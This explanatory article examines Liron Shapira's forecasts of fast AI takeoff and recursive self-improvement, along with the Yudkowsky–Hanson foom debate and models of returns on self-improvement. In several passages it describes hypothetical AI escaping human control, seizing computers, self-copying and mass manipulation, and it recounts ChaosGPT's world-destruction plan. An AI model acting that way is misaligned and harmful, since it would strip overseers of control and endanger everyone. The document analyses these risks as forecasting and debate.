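# Liron Shapira on fast takeoff, recursive self-improvement and foom

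## What is foom, and when does Liron Shapira expect it?

Foom is slang for a very fast rise in artificial intelligence (AI) from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People who expect foom usually imagine an AI becoming good enough at AI research to improve its own design. The improved version would be even better at the research, and before long one system would surpass every rival and every human overseer. Writers on AI have argued over the idea for almost two decades. The speed matters because people would have time to notice that something had gone wrong if the rise took years, but probably not if it took days.

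Liron Shapira argues for the fast version on Doom Debates, the podcast he started in 2024. *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?* (Shapira, 2026) describes him as a rationalist, startup founder and software engineer who has read Eliezer Yudkowsky for twenty years. He is not an AI researcher. Yudkowsky is the writer who did most to spread the view that AI far beyond human level would probably kill everyone. Rationalists, in this sense, are members of the community that grew up around his essays and the forum LessWrong. Shapira found the essays as a student in about 2007, when Yudkowsky was posting one a day on the blog Overcoming Bias. In *Who Was Liron Shapira BEFORE Doom Debates?*, an interview recorded by the podcaster Theo Jaffee in December 2023, Shapira rated his grasp of the theory as undergraduate-level compared with Yudkowsky's. He thought he was more likely to move towards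 Yudkowsky's view than away from it. His forecasts are judgements based on close reading of one school of thought, not on a formal model.

### Three questions inside one word

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, which is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. Recursive self-improvement is the process of an AI improving AI, including itself, so that each gain helps produce the next. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could also design better machines than people can, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". A foom is a very fast takeoff, usually driven by recursive self-improvement and centred on one system. The word spread through a 2008 debate on the blog Overcoming Bias between Yudkowsky, who thought a foom was likely, and the economist Robin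 Hanson, who did not.

Fully self-improving AI does not exist yet. In the summer of 2026, Der Spiegel (2026) quoted Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, as writing that self-improving systems had not yet arrived but "could arrive before most institutions are prepared."

Arguments about foom tend to conflate three questions: when AI will reach about human level, how long progress beyond that level will take, and whether that progress will include a discontinuity, meaning a jump well above what the earlier trend predicted. A forecaster can combine the answers freely. For example, one could expect human-level AI only in 2070 and superintelligence a week later, or human-level AI next year and then a decade of steady improvement. Smooth progress can also be fast. An ability that doubled every month would show no jump, but it would grow about four thousandfold in a year.

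Shapira's numbers often combine the questions of when foom will arrive and how long the climb will take. A 10% chance of foom within a year, for example, is a claim about both. His best-known number, P(doom), also covers whether the outcome is fatal. P(doom) is a person's subjective probability that AI permanently destroys most of the future's value, which Shapira defines as more than 99% of it.

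### The Turing-test forecast

Liron Shapira's earliest forecast is known only from his later recollection. In *The Most Likely AI Doom Scenario*, a 2025 LessWrong post, he recalled how he would have answered in the years after 2007 if someone had asked him to imagine an AI passing the Turing test (conversing in text so well that people take it for a human). He would have said the world probably had less than a year until recursive self-improvement and foom, after which humans would no longer steer the future. Human-level AI felt many decades away at the time.

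Shapira now counts 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4, as roughly the year AI passed the test. No foom followed in 2024 or the first months of 2025, and he admits in the post, "But I'd have been wrong."

The post introduces a long conversation with Jim Babcock, a programmer on the LessWrong team who had worried about AI for about as long as Shapira had. Babcock was a little more lenient about their shared past. He thought the main failing was that few people in their circle had written much about what AI progress would look like before foom, so there aren't many old predictions to check. That is a fair point about the record, but it does little to defend the forecast Shapira remembers, which was specific enough to test and turned out to be wrong.

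### December 2023: even odds by 2040

When Jaffee interviewed him, a year after ChatGPT's release, Shapira put P(doom) at 50% by 2040. He called this a ballpark figure and was equally happy to give a range of 10% to 90%. His estimate for 2060 was 60%, maybe 70%.

Shapira declined to give a higher probability for dates past 2060. If everyone were still alive then, he would have to ask "why hasn't it foomed yet?" and would start to doubt his assumptions. Each extra decade brings another chance of disaster, but a decade without one is also evidence that the theory behind the forecast is wrong, and at some point the second effect cancels the first.

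In the same interview, he said most clearly what would change his mind. Each time AI does something new without fooming, he said, he should shift his view slightly towards the sceptics'. He would shift it massively only if an AI could pursue goals across the whole of the real world, for instance by running a company better than a human chief executive, and still did not foom. He would also accept that doom was at least a couple of decades away if progress turned out to need data centres a thousand times larger, or preferably a million times.

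He was not confident of having that long. He argued that GPT-4 was safe because nobody could get it to write a short, working program that would set up a profitable web business unaided. "Maybe GPT-5 will be" at the danger level, he added. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and no runaway followed. Counting this as a second failed forecast would be harsh, since a few minutes later he allowed that GPT-5 might belong to an in-between period, when AI earns a bit of money like a hustling amateur. But the remark gives an idea of how soon he thought the danger might arrive.

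### What surprised Shapira and Babcock

When he talked with Babcock in the spring of 2025, Shapira was using AI to write code, learn new subjects and get dermatology advice that he thought was better than a doctor's. He found it hard to understand how AI could do all that and still lack the last bit of general intelligence that would let it reflect on its own thinking and start the loop of recursive self-improvement.

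Babcock answered that language models had separated intelligence from agency, the capacity to hold on to a goal over many steps. Sentence by sentence, the models of early 2025 wrote and reasoned near the top of the human range, but they failed when asked for a 10,000-word paper or a programming job of more than a hundred steps. Neither man had expected such uneven abilities. Shapira had assumed that agency was the trivial part, because if a system always answers well, a few lines of code can keep asking it what to do next and then do it.

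People tried that in 2023. AutoGPT was a small program that had a language model split a task into subtasks, attempt them and split them again. Shapira remembers holding his breath, because he thought even a fairly dim system might get somewhere if it could take enormous numbers of thinking steps. It mostly failed to stay on task. According to Babcock, when someone told a version called ChaosGPT to destroy the world, it planned crank phone calls to buy yellowcake, a uranium concentrate.

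Shapira and Babcock differed slightly over what the models lacked. Shapira suggested a low enough error rate, since one stupid step on the first day can waste the next two weeks. Babcock replied that humans make plenty of errors, probably more than the models do, and get through long tasks because they notice and correct them. The disagreement affects the forecast somewhat. If errors are the whole problem, gradual improvement should fix it, and both men knew of measurements showing that AI could complete steadily longer tasks. If the models lack a distinct skill of keeping a goal in view, that skill might arrive more abruptly.

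They were also surprised by how wide the range of human intelligence turned out to be. Yudkowsky's circle used to draw a line with a mouse at one end, then a long gap, then the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side, to show that AI would pass through the human range very quickly. Babcock conceded that this "didn't pan out very well." He compared GPT-2 to a person who has had a stroke, GPT-3 to someone not very clever who is messing about, and GPT-4 to a college student with an exceptional memory and mediocre reasoning. He also pointed out that the whole series took only a few years, which is still very fast on a historical scale. Shapira accepted that there were more steps within the human range than he had thought, but maintained that the distance from Einstein to superintelligence is far greater than the distance just covered.

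Shapira was also surprised that AI at such an early stage could discuss ethical questions much as a thoughtful human does. Both men welcomed this but doubted that it would restrain a later system trained hard to achieve results.

Shapira and Babcock both still expected foom. Near the end, Shapira asked whether doom, if it came, would look like a rapid foom or like gradual disempowerment, in which humans slowly lose control over many years. Babcock said "fairly sudden, certainly not many decades", and pictured an AI with a strange goal seizing enough computers in its first hour to multiply its resources a thousandfold. Shapira said he expected the same. He was far less definite about the date. Under the post, he told a reader that he had no strong view on whether the best guess was 2026, 2027, 2030 or 2035, except that 2027 seemed a bit soon.

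### The forecasts of 2026

The gap that Babcock had described began to close early in 2026. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could carry out long jobs on a user's computer. In March Liron Shapira told LessWrong readers that he was surprised at how capable it had become while staying friendly and open to correction. He said he had invited the safety researcher Steven Byrnes back on the show to work out how this should affect his P(doom).

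In *Liron’s 700% Productivity Increase, Bernie & AOC’s Datacenter Ban*, a livestream of 25 March 2026, Shapira said that the tool had made him 700% faster at his day job, as if seven of him worked there. Asked whether the takeoff had begun, he said it obviously had. He must have meant the start of the transition rather than a foom, since people were still directing the work. He went on to describe the human's remaining share of that work as a closing gap, and thought a new research paper might shrink it much further within weeks.

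He also conceded to a caller on the same stream that AI agents now reached useful goals calmly, without grabbing money or power along the way, and that this had gone better than he feared. He did not expect it to last, because he thought the next generation would be trained more directly to get results and would behave differently.

On 6 June 2026, at the LessOnline conference in Berkeley, Shapira (2026) defended the claim that "godlike" superintelligence was coming soon. By "godlike" he meant an AI whose achievements would astonish us as much as the civilisation of 2046 would astonish a visitor from the year zero. By "soon" he meant within ten years, though he said 2050 would still be "pretty soon". When an opponent argued that limits on electric power would delay superintelligence until at least 2032, Shapira replied that he was fine with 2032. He claimed no better insight into dates than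 serious forecasters, whose uncertainty he put at five or ten years either way.

A couple of weeks later he was more exact. Shapira, in *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, a conversation with the podcaster Peter Clarke, gave three figures:

- a 10% chance of a foom in the next year, "maybe two years";
- about 40% that by the early 2030s an unstoppable AI has escaped human control, with the result that everyone dies or nearly all of the future's value is lost;
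- a P(doom) of 50% by 2050.

The episode notes shorten the first of these to "10% P(Foom)", which is misleading because the figure covers only the next year or two. He gave Clarke no number for the probability that a foom ever happens. But he said most of his 50% probability of things going wrong comes from the first superintelligent systems improving themselves and not caring what humanity wants. That implies a rough lower limit of 25% for foom, not counting any foom that ends well.

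The three figures also imply that most of the risk before 2050 comes early, with 40 of the 50 percentage points of doom falling before the early 2030s. If the world survived to 2033, 10 of the remaining 60 points would fall before 2050, which is about a one in six chance of doom over seventeen years. That is roughly 1% a year, the same yearly risk that Shapira assigns to a nuclear war that throws humanity back to the Stone Age. This fits what he told Jaffee in 2023, when he already thought that long survival would count against the theory.

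Shapira's estimates are too rough to support much more arithmetic than that. He told Clarke that he would happily move by tens of points in either direction and that any double-digit P(doom) seemed sane to him. He also said he gives 50% partly to show how wrong he thinks people who say 0.01% are. His change from even odds by 2040 to even odds by 2050 also means little, because it is far smaller than the error bars he puts on both.

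### What the revision changed

Shapira's dates moved closer despite the failed Turing-test forecast. In 2007, human-level AI seemed many decades away to him, but in 2026 he gave a 40% chance of a fatal loss of control by the early 2030s. AI progress shortened his timeline, and the absence of foom did little to offset that.

He also still describes much the same mechanism, in which a system learns to improve itself, copies itself and takes resources faster than anyone can respond. By 2026 he put more weight on a new kind of training as the missing ingredient, but in 2023 he had already spoken of adding a memory bank and "a few more conceptual insights" to the existing design.

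Shapira has moved the starting point for foom more than once. At first the trigger was passing the Turing test. In 2025 the missing ability was coherence over long tasks. Claude Code then had a good deal of that coherence, but no foom followed, and by June 2026 Shapira placed the threshold at AI that steers events from beginning to end better than a human brain can. His example was an AI that, told to make a billion dollars with no human input, would do so. Moving the threshold is a reasonable response to evidence, since conversation turned out to need less general ability than nearly everyone in his circle had supposed. But the new threshold is harder to recognize than the old one, and AI could approach it for years without putting the prediction to the test.

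The condition Shapira gave Jaffee in 2023, an AI that runs companies better than people do and does not foom, would be fairly easy to see. He added at the time that he could hardly describe such a case coherently, because he thought a system better than humans at reaching goals would, almost by definition, discover foom as a way to reach them.

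## Why does Shapira think AI would quickly pass far beyond human level?

Shapira's claim to Jaffee about AI discovering foom came at the end of a longer argument. He argues that minds far better than ours are possible, that progress towards them is easy from roughly human level, that AI can make this progress itself, and that extra ability quickly turns into power. Someone can accept any of these claims and reject the next.

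Shapira openly takes most of this argument from others. In *Talking AI Doom with Dr. Claire Berlinski & Friends*, early in 2026, he told a journalist's weekly discussion group that what he was going to say came very much from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. A few months earlier, in *Liron Debunks The Most Common “AI Won't Kill Us” Arguments*, Shapira (2025) had said he agreed with 95% of what Yudkowsky writes.

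### The room above the human brain

Shapira thinks the human brain leaves room for improvement, which he calls headroom. The brain weighs about three pounds and runs on twenty watts. Evolution optimized it roughly as it optimized a bird's wing, which works very well but is not what an engineer would build from first principles. Shapira told Berlinski's group that an engineer could start by replacing the twenty watts with twenty megawatts.

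A million times the power wouldn't necessarily produce a million times the intelligence, so the comparison mainly shows that a machine can escape limits on size and energy that an animal can't. Shapira's better evidence is that people make poor use of what they already know. In the 2023 interview, he argued that a person in 1800 could have followed the theory of relativity if someone had walked them through the steps. Humanity took another century to find it. His extreme example of intelligence was AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that draws perfect conclusions from its evidence and picks the best action. No computer could run AIXI, but the gap between it and a physicist is enormous.

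He also thinks the gap is one of insight as well as speed. Given a hundred years, he could learn some theorems about five-dimensional shapes by manipulating symbols on paper, but he would never have the leaps of insight of a mind suited to the subject.

Shapira thinks logic and computational complexity limit what any intelligence can do. In *Live Q&A*, an April 2026 livestream, he gave the one-time pad as an example. If two people share a long list of random numbers and use each number once, nobody without the list can read their messages, however clever they are. But he sees no reason to think the human brain is near such limits.

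Berlinski wondered whether intelligence might have a limit, say at an IQ of 250. Shapira replied that AIs at that level would still work much faster than people and outnumber them. That is a good answer if the worry is losing control, but it gives up the idea of a mind that sees things we can't. In *Destiny Raises His P(Doom) At The End* (2026), Shapira said that AIs might seem like magicians to us, as we do to our dogs. His guest, the political streamer Steven Bonnell, readily agreed, because the brain evolved for survival and reproduction rather than for logic.

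The best supported part of the argument is that intelligence can go well above human level. Chess programs passed the best humans decades ago and kept improving. The human skull has to be small enough to fit through the pelvis at birth, and nobody has given a good reason why that constraint should set the limit of intelligence. But this doesn't show how long AI would take to get well above human level.

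### Is the slope steep near the human level?

Shapira argues from human evolution that AI would quickly pass human level. Our ancestors separated from those of the other apes only a few million years ago, and in that time the brain roughly tripled in size. Shapira thinks it would have kept growing if larger heads had fitted through the birth canal and larger brains had needed less energy. Long pregnancies and a long, helpless infancy added to the burden. A data centre has none of these anatomical limits. He concludes that small increases in brain size were still producing more intelligence, and that engineers who reach the same point with AI will also be able to get more intelligence from small additions.

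Shapira also argues from the size of the human genome. It holds about three billion letters, or some 750 megabytes, and only part of it concerns the brain. So the algorithms that make an agent smart can't be very complicated, he told Jaffee, "once you kind of know where to look in algorithm space."

This is decent evidence that there is no great barrier to intelligence just above the level of apes, but much weaker evidence about how long it takes to get past that level. A short recipe can take a very long time to find, and this one relies on a childhood of learning to supply what the genes leave out. Evolution may also have favored bigger brains for some narrower reason, such as outwitting rivals in the group. Robin Hanson gives much of the credit to culture instead, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks evolution was not really selecting for general intelligence until late.

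AI's own progress is a more direct test of the steep slope, and it has supported the idea less than Shapira expected. He and Babcock agreed in 2025 that AI had taken years to pass through the human range, which it was supposed to cross almost at once. Babcock did not think this settled the matter. He told Shapira that single ideas had sometimes increased how much a given amount of computing could achieve. He credited dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, with a gain of ten to a hundred times. He credited a gain of about a thousand times to the move from LSTMs, an older design that read text one word at a time, to the transformers behind today's chatbots. One more gain of that size, he said, could take AI from the level of expensive, mediocre graduate students to more intelligence than all of humanity.

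Babcock's figures were estimates made in conversation, and researchers needed years to get the full benefit of transformers after inventing them. But his point holds even if the figures are much too high. If AIs are already near the human level when a similar idea arrives, even a tenfold gain would matter far more than it did in 2017.

### The loop

Shapira expects most of the speed to come from recursive self-improvement. He told Berlinski's group that the early stage had already begun. Engineers at AI companies were going home for the night and returning to find code that AI had written, most of it good. In about a year, he predicted, they would be able to take a week off and leave ten thousand AIs working. Later, an AI would apply the equivalent of a million years of thought to its own design and find far more efficient ways of doing everything.

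More intelligence helps with nearly any goal, so a sufficiently good planner would think of getting more, even without a special urge to improve itself. People have the same incentive but no easy way to rebuild their brains. Shapira told Jaffee that building AI is humanity's slow foom, with us as the "bootloader", the small program that starts up a computer's main one.

Shapira was arguing about this loop in public before he had a podcast. *I Debated Beff Jezos and His "e/acc" Army* (Shapira, 2025) is a recording of his September 2023 debate with Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, a leader of a movement for faster technological progress. The debate opened with foom and the definition of the recursive loop, and later turned to whether algorithms or hardware set the limit.

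By 2026, Shapira had daily experience of an AI doing his job, which he had lacked in 2023. In the March livestream *Liron's 700% Productivity Increase, Bernie & AOC's Datacenter Ban*, he said he kept noticing that a correction he gave Claude Code could have gone into its standing instructions beforehand. If so, the human was contributing a series of small patches, and someone would find a way to automate them.

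This is weaker evidence than it must seem to the people involved. Suppose writing code takes half of an AI researcher's time and becomes seven times faster. The research as a whole speeds up by only 1.75 times, because the other half takes as long as before. The loop requires AI to take over the rest of the work too, including choosing what to try.

Shapira thought Steven Byrnes had the strongest objection on that point. Byrnes expects the next big advance to need a different learning algorithm, one that lets an AI work on a problem for a week and build up real insights. Shapira answered that present models might still reach that advance by doing a great deal of slower, lower-quality thinking about how to build their successor. In June 2026, he told Clarke that he expected another "qualitative breakthrough" at some point. This is consistent with his answer to Byrnes only if current AI can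 find the breakthrough or speed up the people who do, and he and Byrnes disagree about whether it can.

A caller on the March stream raised a different problem, that automated research tends to run into Goodhart's law. When people optimize hard for a measure, it stops measuring what they cared about. An AI that tries to raise its own test scores may improve them without becoming much more capable. Shapira ended the call without responding to this point. The problem probably slows self-improvement rather than stopping it, since researchers can write new tests, but writing good ones is slow.

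On that stream, Shapira compared AI to a nuclear explosion, in which each splitting atom sets off more until the uranium runs out. He could see nothing comparable that would stop AI before it reached the edge of the reachable universe. He added that even if nearly all AIs ran under strict limits, one that escaped them would be enough. But many things could slow AI's self-improvement much sooner, including the supply of chips and electricity and the difficulty of finding the next idea. Whether it runs away depends on how much they slow it.

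### What Yudkowsky worked out

Yudkowsky had identified this as the important question well before Shapira had an audience. In *Recursion, Magic* and *Hard Takeoff*, two of his 2008 posts, he explained why progress by an AI that redesigns itself differs from ordinary technical progress. Researchers had always gained better tools while their brains stayed the same. Once the researcher itself improves, each gain affects the rate of the next. He argued that such a process would most likely either fizzle out or go very fast, because steady progress would need diminishing returns of just the right strength. His nuclear analogy in that series was more careful than Shapira's. In the first reactor, the reaction died away if each neutron led to fewer than one more on average, and it grew if the number was even slightly above one.

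*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) called the unknown quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more ability an AI gains by using its present ability to improve itself. The paper also uses the brain-evolution argument as evidence that the returns did not fall off sharply between apes and humans. Yudkowsky wanted people to write down the competing curves and check them against history.

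Shapira has mostly not taken up that project, and he doesn't estimate the returns. As a working programmer, he describes how much of the job AI has taken over. He also uses a plainer vocabulary, calling intelligence "outcome steering" (finding the actions that bring about a chosen result), and draws on some knowledge of computational limits from his degree.

### A simple model of the returns

The following model is not Shapira's. It is a stripped-down version of one that economists use for technological growth.

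With the number of chips fixed and AI doing all the research, software twice as able does research twice as fast. If each doubling of the total research effort ever spent yields r doublings of software ability, then each new doubling of ability needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. Because the AI doing the work is also twice as fast, the new doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the results are as follows.

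| r | Second doubling | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | about 1,000 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | about 10.7 months | a little over 6 years |
| 2 | about 8.5 months | about 40 months |

If r is 1, each doubling takes as long as the last. If r is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them, and the loop fades. If r is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last. With r = 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months, at which point the formula gives infinite ability. No real system can reach that, so r has to fall as the good ideas run out. Headroom determines how many doublings happen before it does.

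The table also suggests that an r above 1 is not enough for the foom Shapira describes. Even with r = 2, a thousandfold gain takes more than three years if the first doubling takes one year. To get that gain within weeks, the first doubling would have to take days, or r would have to be high and the first doubling quite short. Yudkowsky described a more extreme case in a 1996 essay, in which AIs double their speed after two years, then one year, then six months. His series assumes that ideas never get harder to find.

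On the April livestream, Shapira said that a company three months ahead of its rivals could enter the loop and find that its three months "turn into infinity." The model does support this claim if returns are high and stay high. If two companies have r = 2 and the one three months behind copies nothing, the leader's software is about 1.15 times as able as the follower's at the start and 16 times as able one month before the series runs out. With r = 1, the ratio never changes. A follower who can copy the leader's ideas would keep the gap smaller.

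Estimates of r are rough. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. They drew on how quickly better algorithms had cut the computing needed for a given result, compared with how much research had gone in. All these data come from a time when humans did the research. The range includes a loop that stops almost at once and one that runs faster than anything in the table. Overall, they estimated a probability of about 60% that full automation of AI research would produce more than three years of progress in one year, and about 20% that it would produce more than ten.

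### Would the loop run out of computing power?

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If the number of chips is fixed, a million brilliant researchers may spend most of their time waiting to use them. The table doesn't include this wait, because it equates faster thinking with faster research.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to study whether thinking can substitute for computing power in a company's research. In one version of their model it could, so the self-improvement loop could continue on fixed hardware. A second version accounted for the way experiments on the best models get bigger as the models do. In that version, thinking and computing power were complements, so a shortage of one held back the other. Data on four companies over ten years are not enough to show which version is right, and the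 answer matters enormously for whether AI could keep improving itself without more hardware.

Shapira's argument relies on AI becoming more efficient. In 2023 he thought there might be a large overhang, with the world already having far more hardware than a well-designed AI would need, and that "one data center could be plenty." When a member of Berlinski's group asked about energy, he said he would love a shortage that held AI at its current level for decades, but he didn't expect one. He said that Einstein's brain ran on twenty watts, and that an ordinary MacBook could run AI as good as the best that money could buy a year and a half before. He guessed that in about five years $5,000 would buy a humanoid robot with a superhuman brain. Berlinski mentioned DeepSeek, the Chinese company that got strong results with limited chips.

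The comparison with Einstein shows that a vastly more efficient way of learning exists. A brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first twenty years, which a twenty-megawatt data centre uses in under eleven minutes. Shapira goes further and says that "we've cracked the code", but this assumes what he needs to show. Even if a good design exists, an AI might need a great many experiments to find it. The laptop figure doesn't settle this either, since companies made that progress while adding chips and staff every year.

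### Experiments in the physical world

Experiments that run on chips may have to wait for them, but they are fast once they start. Drugs, materials and new chip factories need physical tests, and a smarter scientist cannot make cells grow ten times as fast. The usual reply is that an AI could do much of the work in simulation.

That reply is hardly needed for improving software, where the experiments are already computations and the limit is the number of chips. It is also strong where people know the rules exactly, as in chess, but weaker where they don't. A simulation of a cell contains only what biologists already know about cells, so someone has to check its predictions against real ones. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has pointed to a related difficulty in AI training. When a task takes days, an AI has to do days of work before anyone can tell whether it did well. But as Patel himself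 noted, progress had remained fast as of April 2026, so this has not been the obstacle it seemed to be.

Shapira's answer is roughly that better thinkers need fewer observations. He told Jaffee that the Michelson–Morley experiment, the 1887 test that helped lead to relativity, had only a few possible outcomes, and that a good enough reasoner could have worked through them in advance. In November 2025 he cited the James Webb Space Telescope, which had to unfold correctly in space on the first attempt and did, although nobody could fully reproduce those conditions on Earth. The telescope is a fair example of reasoning replacing trial and error, but it also shows how slow that can be, because it took about twenty-five years to develop and its engineers tested everything they could on the ground.

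The need for physical tests is therefore a serious reason to doubt that AI would remake industry or medicine within weeks, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the software itself could improve quickly.

### A world that is easy to act on

Shapira thinks the software could then do a lot with its ability because the world is unusually exposed. Almost all computers connect to one network, their security is poor, and people are open to persuasion. He told Berlinski's group that viruses had at times taken control of a third of the internet. That seems too high, since estimates for the most famous outbreaks are nearer a tenth, but even a tenth is a serious failure of security.

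He also believes that many large, easy gains are still available because nobody has noticed them. In early 2026 he gave an example from his own trade, saying that the median programmer had not yet tried the new AI coding tools, so anyone who had could make easy money for about a year. An AI acting for itself would not have to wait for people to notice such opportunities.

One of Berlinski's guests brought up the physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea that the universe is computationally irreducible, meaning that for many processes, the only way to learn the outcome is to run every step. Shapira agreed, adding that nobody can predict where three bodies orbiting one another will be in a hundred years. But he thought that if this ruled out powerful AI, it would also have ruled out humans putting tigers in zoos or sending rockets to Mars. Engineers look for the parts of nature that behave predictably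 and build on those, and he doubts that people have found more than a fraction of them.

Bryan Cantrill, a co-founder of the computer maker Oxide, thinks this misses what engineering is like. In a talk that Shapira reviewed in January 2025, Cantrill argued that building things in the physical world depends more on teamwork, character and resilience than on intelligence, and that no AI will do it better than a team of people. Shapira wrote in *Superintelligent AI vs. Real-World Engineering* that he completely disagreed. Cantrill is surely right that hardware fails in ways that no plan foresees. But an engineer's resilience largely consists of noticing the failure, working out the cause and trying again, all of which a machine could learn to do. The better objection is about timing. Weaker AIs will have had some time to repair the security holes and pick the low-hanging fruit before any superintelligence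 arrives, and the less time they get, the more exposed the world will still be.

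## Where do Shapira and Robin Hanson disagree?

A superintelligence would find the world's weak points undefended only if it arrived well ahead of other capable AIs. The economist Robin Hanson has doubted since 2008 that any single system would get that far ahead.

That year he and Yudkowsky argued about it in a long exchange of blog posts, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools help to improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. He thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed an audience the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team didn't take over any industries, and it lost most of its funding in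 the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that what mattered was how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. He thought this explained why Engelbart hadn't taken over the world as human brains had.

Shapira wanted to add a chapter to that debate, perhaps the last one. He announced his own two-hour debate with Hanson on LessWrong in July 2024, giving his P(doom) as around 50% and Hanson's as below 1%. *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis* (Shapira, 2024) later presented the most substantial 30% of the conversation with his commentary. Shapira estimated that his live arguments had been about 60% as good as he could manage with time to think, so some of his best replies appear only in the commentary, and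 Hanson had no chance to answer them.

### Hanson expects an explosion too

Hanson argues from economic history that innovation combines invention with diffusion, the spread of an invention to the people who can use it, and that diffusion usually matters more. A region that gets ahead does so largely by trading with everyone else, so its growth tends to raise theirs too. Some places have grown faster than the world for a while and then declined, but the longest periods of steady growth have been those of the world as a whole.

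The same history leads Hanson to expect a sharp acceleration. In *AI Risk Again* (2023), he wrote that the world economy now doubles about every fifteen years. He expects a transition sometime in the next few centuries that lasts roughly a decade, after which the economy might double every few months or faster. He thinks AI is the most likely cause, partly because a fully automated factory could already double itself in a few months. In his commentary, Shapira gives Hanson's figure as two months.

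An economy that doubles every fifteen years grows about 5% a year. If it doubled every two months, it would double six times in a year, becoming 64 times as large. Hanson also thinks an even faster period could begin a year or two later.

Shapira and Hanson agree that AI could bring much faster growth than any on record, and they disagree mainly about whether one system would gain a large lead over the rest. Shapira thinks growth might be even faster. Like Yudkowsky in 2008, he suggested that growth could accelerate sharply once AI improves the system that does the thinking. Hanson answered that every earlier transition had also removed some limit, and each time the growth rate jumped and then settled at a new level.

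### A century to human-level AI

They were much further apart on dates. Hanson told the forecasting group AI Impacts in September 2019 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and perhaps several. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* gives his reasoning, which depends on how "lumpy" progress is. If AI could arrive in one leap and the average wait was two hundred years, it would have a half-percent chance of arriving each year, which is enough to worry about now. But Hanson argued that most innovation consists of many small steps. His examples were the best locomotives of each year since about 1800, whose performance rose fairly smoothly, and academic citations, of which the few most famous papers get only a small share. If AI advances like that, and seventy years of work have brought it at most halfway, the other half is very unlikely to come in the next five years.

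In his conversation with Shapira, Hanson used one measure of AI progress, the share of jobs that machines do more cheaply than people. He said it was "not at all crazy" that humans would still be better at some jobs in 2100. Shapira preferred to look at how many fields AI had entered and how well it did in each. He said Waymo's driverless cars hadn't put many people out of work by 2024, but they could handle the whole San Francisco Bay Area and were something like ten times safer than a human driver.

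Hanson's estimate of a century now looks far too long as a forecast of what AI can do. In 2023 he could reassure readers that chatbots were especially unlike the broadly able, self-improving agents people feared. That point is much less reassuring now that programming agents finish long jobs by themselves. His estimate is still open as a forecast of when AI will do most jobs, since people still held most of them in 2026. Even if he is badly wrong about the date, he could be right that AIs will advance together.

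### Would one system pull away?

Shapira argues that Hanson's emphasis on diffusion supports foom. If spreading innovations is the slow part, a machine mind with more computing power than all of humanity has an enormous advantage, because one part of it can pass a discovery to another in under a millisecond. Shapira thinks setting the diffusion time to zero in Hanson's own model already makes a strong case for foom.

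How much instant spreading of ideas would speed up growth depends on how long everything else takes. Suppose that spreading ideas takes three-quarters of the time and inventing them takes a quarter. Instant spreading would then make growth four times as fast, so an economy that doubled every fifteen years would double in a little under four. That is still much slower than doubling in two months, let alone a foom. Shapira adds that AI would also invent vastly faster, but the argument then depends on the claim that self-improvement has high returns, which Hanson hasn't granted.

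Every large AI would also have quick internal communication, so it gives AI an edge over people but doesn't give one AI an edge over its rivals. Hanson pointed out in *AI Risk Again* that a venture can only foom alone if it keeps others from using its key innovation the whole time. In 2008 he had listed conditions that determine how far a winner gets ahead. He wrote that our form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of any other, but that farming and industry produced much less lopsided results, mainly because information leaked more easily. AI companies hire one another's staff and publish some of their research, which favours Hanson's view. But an AI that made its own discoveries inside one data centre might leak much less.

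Shapira has a better answer to the idea that the world grows together. Apes and tigers have not shared in the human economy's growth, and horses lost their place in it once engines replaced them. He argues that people of very different ability still grow richer together because nearly all of them can do work worth paying for and because people care about one another. Both conditions could fail to hold between AIs and humans.

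This seems right but incomplete, because the comparison with horses leaves out property. Unlike horses, humans would enter an AI economy with land, shares and legal rights, and Hanson expects them to live well on those. He wants AIs to use the same courts, banks and governments as people, so that they have ties to us by the time they are stronger. Shapira asked about his grandfather's family, who were Jews in Poland, where the law did not protect them. Hanson said people had to look out for sudden changes in the law. Shapira later wrote that he should have explained that Poland stood for the whole world in his analogy, with nowhere else to go.

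That is a serious worry about living alongside much stronger AIs, but it does little to support foom, because engines in general replaced horses and no single engine took over the world.

Hanson compares future AIs to corporations. Large companies are already far better than any one customer at designing products and advertisements, and they try to trick us, but competition keeps the damage tolerable. *AI Risk Again* extends this comparison to control. Managers and politicians skim off some of the value that should go to owners and citizens, and Hanson thinks humans could still have a rich future if AIs skimmed off two or four times as much. An AI venture would occasionally suffer the equivalent of a coup, but each venture would be a small part of the world.

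Shapira replied in his commentary that companies are only mildly superintelligent, since they think with human brains and can't hire without limit. The superintelligence he had in mind could copy itself a billion times, and every copy would be much better than the best human at everything. In the debate, he had described an AI manipulating everybody on the internet at once to get energy for a project. Hanson answered that this might hold "if there was only one of them", but not with billions of AIs at similar levels, since other people would have AIs protecting them.

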